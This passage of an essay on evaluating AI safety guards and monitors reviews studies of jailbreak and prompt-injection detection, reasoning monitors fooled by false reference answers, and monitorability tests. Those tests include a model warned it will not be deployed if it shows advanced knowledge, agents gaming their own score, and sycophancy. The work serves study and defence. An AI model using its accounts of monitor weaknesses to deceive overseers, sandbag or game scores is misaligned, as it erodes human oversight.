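The policy list helped a little with decomposition attacks and hardly at all with injections. Pramod and colleagues also checked whether the guard did badly because they had merged several messages into one to fit its input format. Separating the messages lowered its AUROC on injections by 0.012, so merging them wasn't the cause. They couldn't give the policy list to another guard, Qwen3Guard, because it doesn't accept a custom policy. Its AUROC was 0.897 on decomposition attacks and 0.634 on injections.

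Most of Llama Guard 4's shortfall on injections therefore remained after it received the policy. One explanation is that training had fixed what it classifies as harmful too firmly for a new list of categories to change it. Another is that a list of categories is the wrong kind of policy for this task. Gemma 4 did well when its prompt instructed it to judge the agent's action instead of the conversation's content, and a list of prohibited topics may not convey that. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

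*RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two guards given the same policy library. The RePolicy guard, which has 4 billion parameters, chooses relevant policies from the library, reads them in full and then judges a transcript. Its average F1 across six agent benchmarks was 88.15. DynaGuard, a guard of the same size that accepts policies written by its users, averaged 76.52. The 11.6-point difference can't come from one guard having policies that the other lacked. But RePolicy had trained on about 20,000 transcripts that its developers had matched to policies from this library, and DynaGuard had not. The paper also has no DynaGuard run without the policies, so we don't know how much access to the library changed DynaGuard's score.

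The general-purpose models in the same table received no policies, only the transcript and a short instruction to decide whether the agent had behaved safely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still averaged 84.17, 4 points behind RePolicy. The missing same-information baseline is Claude with the policy library in its prompt, which anyone with access to the model could run. Adding the library might close the gap or make little difference. RePolicy trained without the policy-selection step scored 85.83, compared with 58.47 for the untrained model it started from, so most of its improvement came from other parts of the training.

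The F1 scores are also hard to compare because unsafe transcripts make up between 50% and 100% of each of the six test sets. With the F1 formula from the R-Judge example, a program that always answers "unsafe" would average 79.8 across the six, higher than DynaGuard and 15 of the other 18 outside systems. On one of them, OpenAgentSafety, that program would score 79.1, while RePolicy scored 62.79. As with R-Judge, a low F1 doesn't prove that a guard can't tell safe from unsafe, but the high score of a constant answer makes an 11.6-point difference hard to interpret.

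Yan and colleagues told every system in the OwlSight comparison which behaviour to look for. Their score multiplies the share of positive cases caught by the share of negative cases passed, so flipping a coin scores 25 out of 100. Given a specific description of the behaviour, the best of four guard models scored 48.79, and the other three scored between 11.27 and 26.38. OwlSight and the best general-purpose model, Qwen3.8-Flash, both scored just under 70. The guard models did poorly even with the description, but there was no run without it, so it is unclear whether the description helped.

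The same study does contain a useful comparison between specific and broad descriptions. A specific description might be that the reasoning leaks the password to a certain email account, and a broad one that it leaks private information. With broad descriptions, Qwen3.8-Flash fell to 55.09 while OwlSight fell only to 66.80, so OwlSight's lead grew from 1.3 points to 11.7. For privacy alone, Qwen3.8-Flash dropped from 66.74 to 7.52 and OwlSight from 75.35 to 64.49.

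One likely reason is that OwlSight was trained on thousands of labelled examples of how its developers apply the broad categories, whereas Qwen3.8-Flash had to guess what they meant by a privacy leak. In Xu's breakdown of a monitor's shortfall, this would count as missing knowledge. A buyer with a different idea of privacy might not benefit from OwlSight's training, and could instead give the general-purpose model a specific description of what counts as a leak.

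### Guards that read what no deployed guard could

An evaluator can also give the proposed method too much information. This is easy to do by accident when testing attacks, because benchmarks store the harmful request behind each attack, which the attacker's message may not state plainly. A deployed guard would receive only the message, but an evaluation can give it the stored request instead.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much this changes the credit a guard gets. When a protected model refuses a request, either the guard has blocked it or the model has declined to answer. The guard replaces the model's reply with a fixed sentence, so they counted its blocks by searching for that exact sentence. They used a language-model judge to count the model's own refusals. The guard's share is its blocks divided by all refusals. They tested WildGuard in front of two models, with 100 requests in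 each test.

| What WildGuard read | Blocked by WildGuard | Refused by the model | WildGuard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harmless sentence sent with a picture | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The message the attacker sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the message | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The guard, the models and the harmful requests were the same in all three settings, and many papers would report each result as the success rate of attacks against a model protected by WildGuard. Attackers can create the first two settings in a real system, but the third can exist only in a test, because a defender who already had the plain request would have no attack left to detect.

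Letting WildGuard read the plain request instead of what the attacker sent inflates its apparent benefit. Without a guard, between 39% and 60% of the text attacks succeeded, depending on the model and the kind of attack. WildGuard lowered the success rate by 9 to 20 points when it read what the attacker had sent, and by 38 to 59 points when it read the plain request.

The guard's share of refusals doesn't measure how much harm the guard prevented. In one test, WildGuard blocked 28 messages but reduced successful attacks by only 9, so many of the attacks it blocked would probably have failed anyway. With the pictures, the model's own refusals can hide the guard's inability to process images. One model refused 91 of 100 harmful pictures after a text-only guard had blocked none of them. With the multimodal guard, there were 100 refusals, 99 of them from the guard.

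The largest change came from a defence called ECSO, which has the model check its own answers when a request includes an image. It works in four steps:

1. The model answers the request.
2. The model decides whether its answer is harmful. If not, ECSO returns the answer.
3. Otherwise, the model describes the image in words.
4. The model answers again, using the description in place of the image.

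Steps 2 to 4 each contain a copy of the user's request. In the original test, the program filled these copies with the plain request from the benchmark. The researchers attached an unrelated picture to each attack, which activated ECSO. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite succeeded 68% of the time without the picture and 5% with it, an apparent benefit of 63 percentage points. When the program filled the copies with the message the attacker had sent, the benefit was 3 points, which was not statistically significant.

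Zhang and colleagues had predicted that the plain request would help mainly in step 2, where the model looks for harm. They tested this by supplying it to one step at a time on two other models. In step 2, it changed the success rate by at most 4 points in either direction, and no change was significant. In step 4, it lowered the rate by 18 and 26 points in the two tests where the full effect was large. The plain request therefore hadn't made ECSO better at recognising attacks. In step 4, the model was answering the plain request instead of the attacker's message, and the plain request is much easier to refuse. The 63-point benefit therefore mostly measures how the model handles requests that the attacker never sent.

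Not every defence benefits from having the plain request. SemanticSmooth rewrites a message in several ways, collects an answer to each version and chooses among the answers by vote. Giving the voting step the plain request changed the attack's success rate by at most 3 percentage points. Against one kind of attack, the rewriting lowered the success rate from 57% to 2% whether or not the voting step had the plain request.

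Even careful evaluators can easily make this error. The published code for ECSO has a single field for the user's prompt, so it can't distinguish the attacker's message from the request behind it. Zhang and colleagues also read the code of four other test programs and of a widely used benchmark, which stores the two texts side by side without marking which is which. They found no other published score that this error had inflated. The only confirmed case is in their own measurements, and we don't know how many other evaluators have made the error.

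### Monitors that know the answer

Tests of reasoning monitors often use questions with known answers, so testers can give the monitor the answer. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) examined how this affects the results in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. Three language models each solved 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, and numbered the steps in their reasoning. Physicists and language models then looked for the first false step in each of the 237 solutions, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of these solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a correct answer despite a mistake in the reasoning.

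Eight language models acted as monitors and judged whether each solution contained an error, once without the reference answer and once with it. In the second case, the prompt described the reference answer as known to be correct and warned that a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

| Average of eight monitors | Without the answer | With the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, all solutions | 63.7% | 79.6% |
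| Balanced accuracy, solutions with a correct answer | 58.6% | 59.7% |
| Recall on correct answers with faulty reasoning | 52% | 44% |
| First false step identified exactly | 26.1% | 37.9% |

The monitors' overall gain of 16 points could come from comparing final answers with the reference answer rather than from checking reasoning better. Most of the gain came from solutions with a wrong answer, where recall rose by 30 points, and a monitor can find these by comparison without reading the steps. About 5 of the 16 points came from sound solutions, which the monitors passed 75.7% of the time when given the reference answer and 65.5% without it. Comparison could also explain this, since a matching answer is a reason to pass a solution. It doesn't help with correct answers that have faulty reasoning, and there was no evidence of a gain on these. Recall fell by 8.3 points, with a 95% confidence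 interval from a fall of 19.6 points to a rise of 3.0.

A simple rule flags a solution only if its final answer differs from the reference. It catches all 83 wrong answers, misses the 24 correct answers with faulty reasoning, and passes all 130 sound solutions. Its recall is 83 out of 107, or 77.6%, so its balanced accuracy is (77.6% + 100%) / 2 = 88.8%. This is 9 points higher than the average monitor with the same reference answer. Someone who compared a monitor that had the answer with a baseline that lacked it could report a large advantage, even though the monitor would do worse than a rule that doesn't check the reasoning at all.

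The result for correct answers with faulty reasoning rests on only 24 solutions, and the lead author had to settle the label for 16 of them. Most of the mistakes were minor. In eight cases, the model corrected itself or made the mistake while exploring an approach, and only two solutions had a serious flaw in the argument for the answer. A monitor could reasonably have accepted some of the others.

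Yeadon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which they kept each solution the same and changed only the reference answer. For 82 solutions with a wrong answer, they told seven of the monitors that this answer was correct. The share of solutions flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true reference and 38.9 points lower than with no reference. So a false reference that matched the solution's answer made the monitors miss errors they would otherwise have caught.

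In 177 cases, a monitor without a reference answer had named the exact step where a solution first went wrong. The monitors then passed only 2 of those solutions when given the true reference, but 98 when given the false one. The false reference also affected stronger monitors. Claude Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the flawed solutions without a reference and 19.2% with the false one.

In the reverse test, the researchers gave the monitors a wrong reference answer for 50 sound solutions. The share flagged was 58.0 percentage points higher than with the true reference. In 82.9% of the new flags, the monitor placed the supposed error in a middle step of the reasoning rather than in the conclusion. An explanation that names a specific step therefore doesn't prove that the monitor checked the argument, because it may have started from the mismatch between the solution's answer and the reference.

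False references also occur by accident. When the researchers closely reviewed 99 of the exam's questions, they found that 16 had a reference answer that was wrong or made no physical sense. They corrected these answers for the questions they kept. An evaluator who didn't would sometimes use a false reference without knowing it.

### When access is the product

A company selling a multimodal guard could object to the demand for equal inputs, because its customers want to stop harmful requests and are paying partly for the ability to read images. Giving a competing guard that ability would remove a real advantage from the comparison. Results for Pixtral, a model that often answers harmful requests sent as pictures, support this objection. Zhang and colleagues found that 60% of such requests succeeded with no guard, 59% and 61% with the two text-only guards, and 2% with the multimodal guard.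 For a customer choosing between these three products, the unequal comparison is the right one.

The objection is weaker if the customer can buy the access separately. A program that reads text in images might give WildGuard most of what it lacked in this test, perhaps at a lower price than a new guard. In the payment example, the company needed access to the account records, and once it had that access, a one-line rule made fewer errors than the language-model monitor. Policies are even easier to share, since a customer can put a written policy in any model's prompt. If only one side of a comparison has the policy, the customer can't tell from the results whether to buy a new guard or add the policy to the old one's prompt.

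The extra information must also be available outside the test. The plain request behind an attacker's message is not, so the 99% share and the 63-point benefit can't be used to sell a guard. Reference answers are a less clear case, because a trusted answer is sometimes available, for example when a laboratory reruns calculations it has already verified. Yeadon and colleagues point out that relying on such an answer isn't necessarily irrational, since a reliable answer is evidence of whether the reasoning contains an error. But a customer who has a trusted answer can also use the rule that compares answers, which costs almost nothing and scored higher than the average monitor.

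A reasoning monitor is most useful where that rule fails, either because the person overseeing the model doesn't know the answer or because the model reached an acceptable answer in an unacceptable way, such as by cheating on a test of its code. A score that depends on a trusted answer is a poor guide to both situations. The monitor wouldn't have the answer in the first, and the 24 physics solutions provide no evidence that having it would help in the second.

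An unequal comparison is enough to support a seller's claim that its product stops more attacks than a competitor's. If the seller also claims that its method of judging is better, it needs another test in which the competing product receives the same images, policies or records. If that product can't accept an input, as when a text-only guard is given a picture, a converter can often supply the same facts in a form it can read. Any errors the converter makes then count against the baseline, so the seller should report how much information the conversion lost.

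## Ablations that separate information from method

Giving two products the same inputs shows which one judges better, but not how much of the original difference came from the inputs. To measure both, an evaluator can run an ablation, which means removing or changing one component or input and measuring the effect on performance. Ablations in machine-learning papers usually remove parts of the new method. Separating information from method also requires varying the inputs to both the baseline and the new method.

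### Filling in the four cells

The procedure has four steps:

1. List every field the label depends on. In the payment example, these are the amount and the account's spending limit. The definition of a violation belongs on the list too, because a guard can have the full transcript and still look for the wrong thing.
2. Write down which of these fields each method receives, whether through its prompt, its tools or its training examples.
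3. Keep the method fixed and add one missing field at a time, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged.
4. Keep the fields fixed and swap the methods.

In the payment example, the spending limit is the only missing field, so two methods give four cells:

| Balanced accuracy | Transcript only | Transcript and account record |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 50% | 99% |
| Language model | 50% | 92% |

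The account record adds 49 points for the rule and 42 for the language model. Replacing the rule with the language model changes nothing without the record and loses 7 points with it. Each factor's main effect is the average of its two effects: 45.5 points for the record and −3.5 for the language model. These add up to the 42-point advantage that a paper could have reported. The interaction is the difference between the record's two effects, 42 − 49 = −7 points.

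When the interaction isn't zero, the credit each factor gets depends on which one the evaluator changes first. If the evaluator adds the record first, information gets 49 points and the method gets −7. If the evaluator swaps the methods first, the method gets 0 and information gets 42. The main effects average these results, but they give equal weight to the transcript-only column, where neither system is useful. A company that has the account record needs only the right-hand column, which is the same-information comparison.

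Adding a field sometimes means adding a step, and the step can affect the result by itself. In one condition, Yeadon and colleagues showed a monitor its earlier verdict on a physics solution, revealed the reference answer and let it revise the verdict. Because the monitor might revise its verdict just from being asked to reconsider, they also ran a control that asked it to reconsider but withheld the answer.

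### A second run and a rule for using it

Xu ran this kind of experiment on monitors looking for leaks of another customer's data, in the version where no monitor can beat 50% from a single response. The monitor lacks the answer the assistant would have given if the other customer's data had been different. An evaluator can get that answer by changing the other customer's data and running the same request again. If the stated value changes, it came from the other customer's data.

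The other factor was a written rule to block the response if the value differs between the two runs and approve it if the value is the same. Xu worded the rule identically with and without a second run. When there was none, Xu instructed the monitor to imagine one. In two more conditions, the monitor received the user's true value from the stored records instead of a second run.

| What the monitor had | Without the rule | With the rule |
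|---|---|---|
| A single response | 50.5% | 50.4% (imagined second run) |
| An executed second run | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The stored true value (six of the nine models) | 68.2% | 100% |

The first two rows cover all nine models and make a clean two-by-two comparison. The second run adds 15.3 points without the rule and 39.6 with it. The rule adds nothing without the second run and 24.2 points with it. The main effects are about 27 points for the second run and 12 for the rule, and the interaction is 24.3 points. The rule would therefore look worthless if it were added first, but would appear to account for more than half of the improvement if it were added last.

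The rule fails on its own because the monitor has no second run to compare with the first. When it had to imagine the second run's value, its guess matched the real value 1.2% of the time, while picking at random from the four possible values would have matched 25% of the time. In 62% of cases the monitor repeated the value it had already seen, and it then nearly always approved the response, as the rule requires. When it imagined a different value, the rule required it to block the response, but it did so only 15% of the time.

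Providing the information without the rule was also not enough. One model scored 49% when it had the user's true value but not the rule, while all six models scored 100% with both. The models could evidently compare two values but often didn't do so without an instruction. A line of code that compares the stated value with the stored one would also score 100%, so the table's best result doesn't justify using a language model. A deployed monitor may not have the stored value, but it could rerun the request if its operator allowed that, so 90% is the more realistic score.

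Whether the rule counts as method or information is debatable, because it also tells the monitor how to recognise a leak. Xu calls it a procedure. An evaluator can measure what the rule contributes by varying it separately, as Xu did with wrong-type leaks, such as a blood group in place of an address. Adding one sentence that asked whether the value was the right kind for the field raised the average of seven models from 58.9% to 83.8%. In the version where a single response contains no evidence, the same sentence left the models at chance.

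The size of the interaction varies with the task. Xu repeated the experiment on sycophancy, where an assistant's verdict on a claim follows the user's stated opinion. In the second run, the user states the opposite opinion about the same claim. This run raised the average to 80.6% without a rule and 83.9% with one, so the rule added only 3.3 points. For GPT-4o, the rule lowered the score from 99% to 89%.

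A flaw in the test data can also distort the table. In Xu's earlier benchmark, where the leaked value was usually the larger or later of the two, models with the stored value and no rule scored about 90%, which would have suggested that the rule hardly mattered. The score fell to 68.2% when Xu removed the pattern.

### Matched access to an audit score

In *Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the information and the method overlap instead of depending on each other. The paper studies AI agents that repeatedly edit model-training code and keep the edits that raise a score. Much of the gain is specific to that score. The paper measures this by dividing the gain on an outside test by the gain on the agent's own score, so a ratio of 1 means the full gain carries over.

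Two components of their new method push the agent towards more varied edits. A third checks an outside audit score every ten edits and undoes recent work if the agent's own score exceeds the audit score by too much. The plain editing loop has no access to the audit score, so comparing it with the full method can't separate the effect of better design from that of better information. They therefore also tested the plain loop with the audit check, and the two variety components without the check.

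| Share of the gain that carried over | No audit score | Audit score every ten edits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| With the two variety components | 0.71 | 0.79 |

The full method beats the plain loop by 0.35, but by only 0.12 when the plain loop can also use the audit score. The variety components add 0.27 when neither side has the audit score. The difference between these two gains is an interaction of −0.15, probably because the components and the audit check prevent some of the same bad edits.

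How the baseline uses the audit score also matters. A simpler version of the plain loop, which just returned the state with the best audit score, reached 0.62 instead of 0.67, so an evaluator who had tried only that version would have overstated the method gap. A method that reads the audit score may also overfit to it. The researchers therefore scored every version on data that no component had read as well, and the full method still led the best audited baseline, with 0.74 against 0.62.

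The component ablation gives different results depending on whether components are added or removed. Adding the three components to the plain loop one at a time raises the ratio by 0.14, 0.17 and 0.23, a total of 0.54. Removing them from the full method one at a time lowers it by 0.04, 0.05 and 0.08, a total of 0.17. All three together raise it by 0.35. Because the components overlap, reporting only removals would understate how useful each one is alone, and reporting only additions would overstate their combined effect.

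### Reasoning, actions or both

OpenAI researchers have used the same approach to find out what a monitor gains from reading a model's reasoning. In their experiments, Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, kept the monitoring model fixed and gave it one of three inputs:

- **Reasoning only:** the model's written reasoning, without tool calls, tool responses or the final answer.
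- **Actions only:** the tool calls, tool responses and final answer, without the reasoning.
- **Everything:** the full record of the run.

The score is the same product of two rates that Yan and colleagues used for OwlSight, so a random monitor gets 0.25 out of 1. Across the test suite, monitors given only the actions did moderately well, those given only the reasoning did significantly better, and those given everything generally did best.

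The better result for reasoning alone doesn't contradict the proof by Anwar and colleagues, which applies only to ideal monitors and to labels that depend on the prompt and the action. Some of OpenAI's labels instead concern why the model acted as it did.

These "why" labels come from intervention tests. In one, the researchers ask a model a cybersecurity question and warn it that it won't be deployed if it turns out to have advanced knowledge of the subject. The control arm uses the same question without the warning. The monitor has to decide whether the warning influenced the model's answer. In both arms, the researchers tell the monitor that the model received the warning, which is deliberately false in the control arm. This keeps the monitor's instructions the same, so any difference in its verdicts has to come from the model's outputs. If the researchers mentioned the warning only in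 the other arm, a monitor in the control arm might also misinterpret its absence.

The three inputs are reasoning alone, actions alone, and both together, which leaves out a monitor that sees neither. In the intervention tests, that monitor would receive the same input in both arms, so it could only guess. In other tests it might do better, because some tasks make misbehaviour much more likely than others. Its score would measure how much a monitor can infer from the task alone.

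Guan and colleagues also found that information and method interact. Letting a weak monitor think for longer improved its scores, and improved them more steeply when the monitor could read the monitored model's reasoning. Testing longer thinking only on an action-only monitor would therefore have underestimated how much it can help.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) proposes that developers report "uplift", which is how much better a monitor performs when it sees a model's reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind already publish results for all three inputs, and Anthropic compares monitors with and without the reasoning on a sabotage test. The companies' tasks and metrics differ too much for their results to be compared with each other. The results can also go out of date quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI reported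 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, so uplift measured on those models may not apply to it.

"Access to the reasoning" can mean several things. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a ladder of observability that runs from a model's internal activations to its raw written reasoning, the provider's summary, and the explanation in the user interface. A summary can remove hesitations and self-corrections that a monitor would need, or make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. These losses are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure them because its experiments cover only the activations and the raw reasoning. An evaluator could measure them by running the same monitor on each level in turn.

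Sometimes a small part of the reasoning contains most of what a reader uses. In *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026), language models answered questions with the help of reasoning they had written earlier. The last line alone gave accuracy within 2 points of the full text, while removing only that line lowered accuracy by 2.9 to 8.5 points. A summary no longer than the reasoning did about as well on one set of questions and 2.2 to 2.7 points better on another, but the researchers built it from sentences already known to contain the answers, so it was given information about where the answers were. Although the study tested question answering rather than detecting misbehaviour, the same control would suit monitors. If a monitor does as well with the last line as with the full reasoning, its score is not evidence that it followed the argument.

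Reasoning also tends to repeat facts from the prompt, so adding it can appear to help a monitor more when the monitor lacks the prompt. An evaluator should test the monitor both with and without the prompt.

### Policies as a field

A policy can also be missing, complete or somewhere in between. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested models that predict whether an agent's current or later actions will break a safety rule. The predictor received one of three kinds of policy:

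- the full rules for the current task
- rules extracted from a set of training cases
- general safety guidance, which they tested only on household tasks

They crossed these with two prediction methods. A direct predictor judges a future step straight away, while an iterative one first predicts each step in between. The labels were always based on the same rules, so breaking a rule counted as a violation even if the predictor hadn't received that rule.

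The full policy often helped predictors catch more violations and name the right rule, but it didn't always give the highest accuracy. These measures can diverge partly because most actions are harmless, so a predictor can have high accuracy while missing many of the risky ones. The better prediction method also varied. With the full policy, Qwen3.5-27B's iterative predictions six steps ahead on office-style tasks were more accurate overall than its direct ones but caught fewer violations. For data this imbalanced, the four cells should contain balanced accuracy or recall at a fixed false-alarm rate.

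Another of their experiments tested whether the content of a prediction matters. A guard predicted the consequences of each action that Qwen3.5-27B proposed, blocked the risky ones and explained why. The guard raised the agent's safety score from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100. When the researchers replaced the explanation with unrelated text, the score rose further, to 88.6, but task completion fell from 82.4 to 71.9. The guard still used its original verdicts to block actions, so the result concerns only the explanations, not the predictions as a whole.

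Reversing the verdicts as well gave a safety score of 90.1 and a completion score of 13.7. The safety score was presumably high because an agent that gets little done breaks few rules. An evaluator who adds a field should therefore also test it with irrelevant text, and check that any safety gain isn't just the result of the agent doing less.

### When more input lowers accuracy

Extra input can hurt a real monitor, which can't always ignore unhelpful fields as an ideal monitor could. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) tested how well language models find errors in AI-written text when given different inputs. For sentences in news summaries, balanced accuracy was 56.5% with the summary alone and 76.9% with the original article as well. Adding a correct summary written by a person then lowered it to 61.8%, and two repeat runs gave nearly the same result.

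The drop came from false alarms, which rose from 31% to 70% of correct sentences. This is probably because two good summaries of an article select different facts. The model seems to have treated a sentence as unsupported when the human summary left out a fact it stated, even though the article contained that fact. Adding the reference answer raised balanced accuracy by about 5 points on questions with a single correct answer, where this can't happen.

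Xu derives an exact condition for when more input hurts a simple kind of monitor, which compares two runs of the same request and blocks the response if any field it checks has changed. If the monitor checks one field that contains 80% of leaks and never changes for harmless reasons, it catches 80% of leaks without false alarms, so its balanced accuracy is 90%. Adding a second field that contains the other 20% of leaks but changes harmlessly half the time makes the monitor catch every leak but also block half of all good responses, so its balanced accuracy falls to 75%. In general, if the checked fields contain a share P of leaks, adding a field with a share p and a harmless-change rate q helps only if p(1 − q)/q is greater than P. In the example, q would have to be below 20%.

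Xu's tests of language models showed the same trade-off. When told to compare only the requested value, the models caught 99.7% of leaks in that value but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere in the response, and flagged 0.9% of clean cases. When told to look for any difference, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but flagged 75.7% of clean cases.

A same-information baseline can therefore lose because it received too much information. If a new monitor picks out the relevant parts of a long record while the baseline has to read all of it, the difference partly measures selection. Selection may be a real strength of the new monitor, but a simple step can often do it too. Kumar and colleagues gave a model only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source. The model found 90.8% of errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the full source, and its false alarms rose from 3.36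 to 3.73 per error-free answer. Giving the model the full source and asking it to cite a numbered source sentence for every complaint cut false alarms to 2.88.

The baseline's designers should be free to choose which fields to use and to add a retrieval step, as long as they make these choices on validation data. A comparison can then include the baseline both with every field and with the fields it does best on. Unlike the summary built from known answer sentences, the selection must not use the correct answers.

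Access to information can also fail to help because a model often doesn't use it. *ResidualAuth* (2026) gave agents a short summary of what they were authorised to do and a tool for looking up the current permission record. With reasoning switched on, a Qwen model used the tool in only 24 of 64 episodes and got all 24 right. In the other 40 it relied on the summary, and overall it did worse than without reasoning. The log suggests that the model did worse because it skipped the lookup, rather than because reasoning made it worse at applying permissions. The overall score can't separate these two problems, but an evaluator can do so by recording each use of the tool and adding a condition in which the record is always in the prompt.

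### Counting tasks instead of rows

Some differences between cells can be noise. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests on household tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra had a confirmed safe success rate of 27.5% with no prediction tool and 22.0% when one was available. But it never used the tool, so the predictions can't have caused the drop. The drop could be due to chance or to the tool being available.

Error bars help identify such differences, but they are often too narrow because researchers treat every result as independent. Suppose the 1,000 payments come from 50 accounts with 20 payments each. A monitor that misreads an account's limit may get many of that account's payments wrong. Treating the payments as independent gives a 95% interval of about 1.7 points either side of the language model's 92%. If errors within an account have a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7 times as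 large, and the interval widens to about 4.4 points either side. More payments from the same 50 accounts would narrow it only slightly.

Resampling by task, also called a cluster bootstrap, avoids this mistake. In the payment example, the evaluator draws 50 accounts at random, allowing repeats, and keeps all the payments and all four methods' results for each account drawn. The evaluator then recalculates the four cells and the differences between them. After repeating this a few thousand times, the evaluator takes the middle 95% of the values for each difference as its interval. Every cell uses the same accounts, so an unusually hard account affects both sides of each comparison.

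The right unit to resample depends on what the rows share. Xu resampled the 40 types of personal data in the test, such as addresses and blood groups. Kumar and colleagues resampled whole answers instead of the individual errors within them. When one response had to satisfy several instructions, they kept all of its results together.

Averaging over models can hide differences in the same way. When Xu lengthened the sessions from 2 to 64 turns, the average score with both the second run and the rule declined smoothly, but only two of the seven models got worse, by up to 39 points. The other five stayed level or improved. An interval around the average wouldn't show this, so researchers should also report the four cells for each model.

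## Rules and structured extraction given the same inputs

The designer of a same-information baseline has to turn the chosen fields into a verdict, either by applying a rule directly or by extracting information from the fields first and then applying the rule. A careless rule makes the new monitor look better than it is, and adjusting the rule on the test cases inflates the baseline's measured performance.

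### Writing the rule

The designer starts from the definition of a violation and writes the shortest condition that checks it. For the invented payments, the rule is:

```
function check_payment(amount, limit):
    if amount is missing or limit is missing:
        return DEFAULT      # "flag" or "pass", fixed before the test
    if amount > limit:
        return "flag"
    return "pass"
```

A rule's condition determines how much of the record it has to read. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) sorts agent policies into four classes, which depend on the current action alone, on earlier data (such as where a payee's details came from), on how long ago something happened, or on the meaning of free text. This kind of rule can't judge the meaning of free text. A rule that reads only the latest action is therefore a weak baseline for a policy about earlier approvals.

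Rules can cover a large share of written policies. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined three benchmarks for agents and judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 of 126 requirements (74%). Of those 93, 88 needed only simple checks, such as confirming that the person cancelling a ticket owns it. The share is approximate because a language model wrote one of the policies and the researchers decided what code could enforce. Code couldn't handle most requirements about tone, invented facts or the order of a conversation, or ones that need common sense, such as judging whether a customer "explicitly" asked for compensation.

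The designer of a rule often has no written policy to start from. Hong and colleagues found that 61% of 80 agent benchmarks state no security or safety requirements, and another 24% state only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". The designer then has to infer what counts as unsafe from labelled examples. The resulting rule is a trained baseline, so it needs separate development and test cases.

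### Freezing the rule and testing it elsewhere

The designer should fix the rule, its thresholds and its default for missing values before running it on the test set. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) did this with programs that grade search results. They developed their prompts on two collections, tried them on a third, froze them, and ran the method once on each test collection. They also tried four ways of correcting the programs' known errors, and none improved the grades of new passages.

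A random split between development and test cases can hide this problem, because near-copies of the same case end up on both sides. In *AIR* (2026), GPT-5 wrote safety rules for agents, but some were too closely tied to the examples and others were too abstract. The cases from one source of coding tasks were so similar that a single rule often covered an entire type of risk, but a different type usually needed a new rule. A stricter test would hold out whole types of risk from development.

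Testing whether someone can write a good rule for a new domain from its policy alone is more useful than testing an old rule there. A payment rule will fail on file deletions, but that is little evidence about rules in general. The rule's designer should receive the new policy but no test cases, and the monitor should receive the same policy in its prompt.

### Twenty lines against nine language models

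In Xu's wrong-type leaks, a user asks for a personal detail and the assistant states a value that belongs to a different kind of field. The membership check looks up the four values that the requested field can take and blocks the reply if the stated value isn't among them. This check takes 20 lines of code and scored 100%. Nine language models that read the same replies averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. More capable models did no better, though nine models are too few to be sure of this.

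The models' basic prompt contained instructions to act as a privacy monitor for a service with many customers and decide whether the reply was safe to release. It omitted the fact that a value of the wrong kind must have come from another customer's record, so a model could identify "O+" as an odd delivery address and reasonably attribute it to a bug.

The added instruction gave seven models this explanation and told them to block any such reply, which raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%. So about 25 of the 41 points between these models and the check arose because the original instructions didn't say what to check or what it meant. Since the check is a fair baseline here, the other 16 points are a better estimate of the gap due to method, and Xu has no explanation for them.

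### AgentTrust's rules and scenarios

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) tested a guard with a much larger set of 170 rules. The guard, also called AgentTrust, checks each action an agent proposes against these rules and returns "allow", "warn", "block" or "review". The main test has 300 scenarios, of which 133 are labelled "allow", 38 "warn" and 129 "block". The last two columns below follow from the published error rates.

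| Method | Exact verdict correct | Dangerous actions let through (of 129) | Safe actions not allowed (of 133) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist of 50 text patterns | 49.3% | 114 | 0 |
| Prompted model (DeepSeek-V3) | 82.3% | 3 | 10 |
| AgentTrust's full rule set | 95.0% | 7 | 3 |
| Rules plus a model judge | 88.0% | 1 | 12 |

The rules' 12.7-point lead over the prompted model comes mostly from differences in the degree of caution. Only 13 of the model's 53 errors were dangerous actions it let through or safe ones it didn't allow. The other 40 were errors on actions labelled "warn", or dangerous actions it sent for review. The prompt offered "review" as an answer, but no scenario in this set has that label, so choosing it always counted as an error. Without the "warn" scenarios, and counting "review" as stopping a dangerous action, the rules' balanced accuracy is 96.2% and the model's is 95.1%.

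The drop from 95.0% to 88.0% when the model is added to the rules has a similar cause. The combined system takes the more severe of the two verdicts. Yang attributes the drop to there being more safe scenarios than dangerous ones, but only 9 of the newly wrong verdicts concerned safe actions. At least 12 concerned actions labelled "warn", which the model judged more harshly. The combined system also let through only 1 dangerous action instead of 7, so a company worried about missed attacks might prefer it.

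Both methods judged the same actions, but the comparison also favours the rules because Yang both developed them and labelled the scenarios, and so knew exactly how the labels worked. The labels follow a written guide that bases the risk level on whether an action is reversible, how far its effects reach and whether it involves credentials, then converts that level into a verdict. The model's prompt lists similar considerations but not the conversion. It also describes reading project files as safe, whereas the guide requires at least a "warn" for reading a `.env` file, which often contains passwords.

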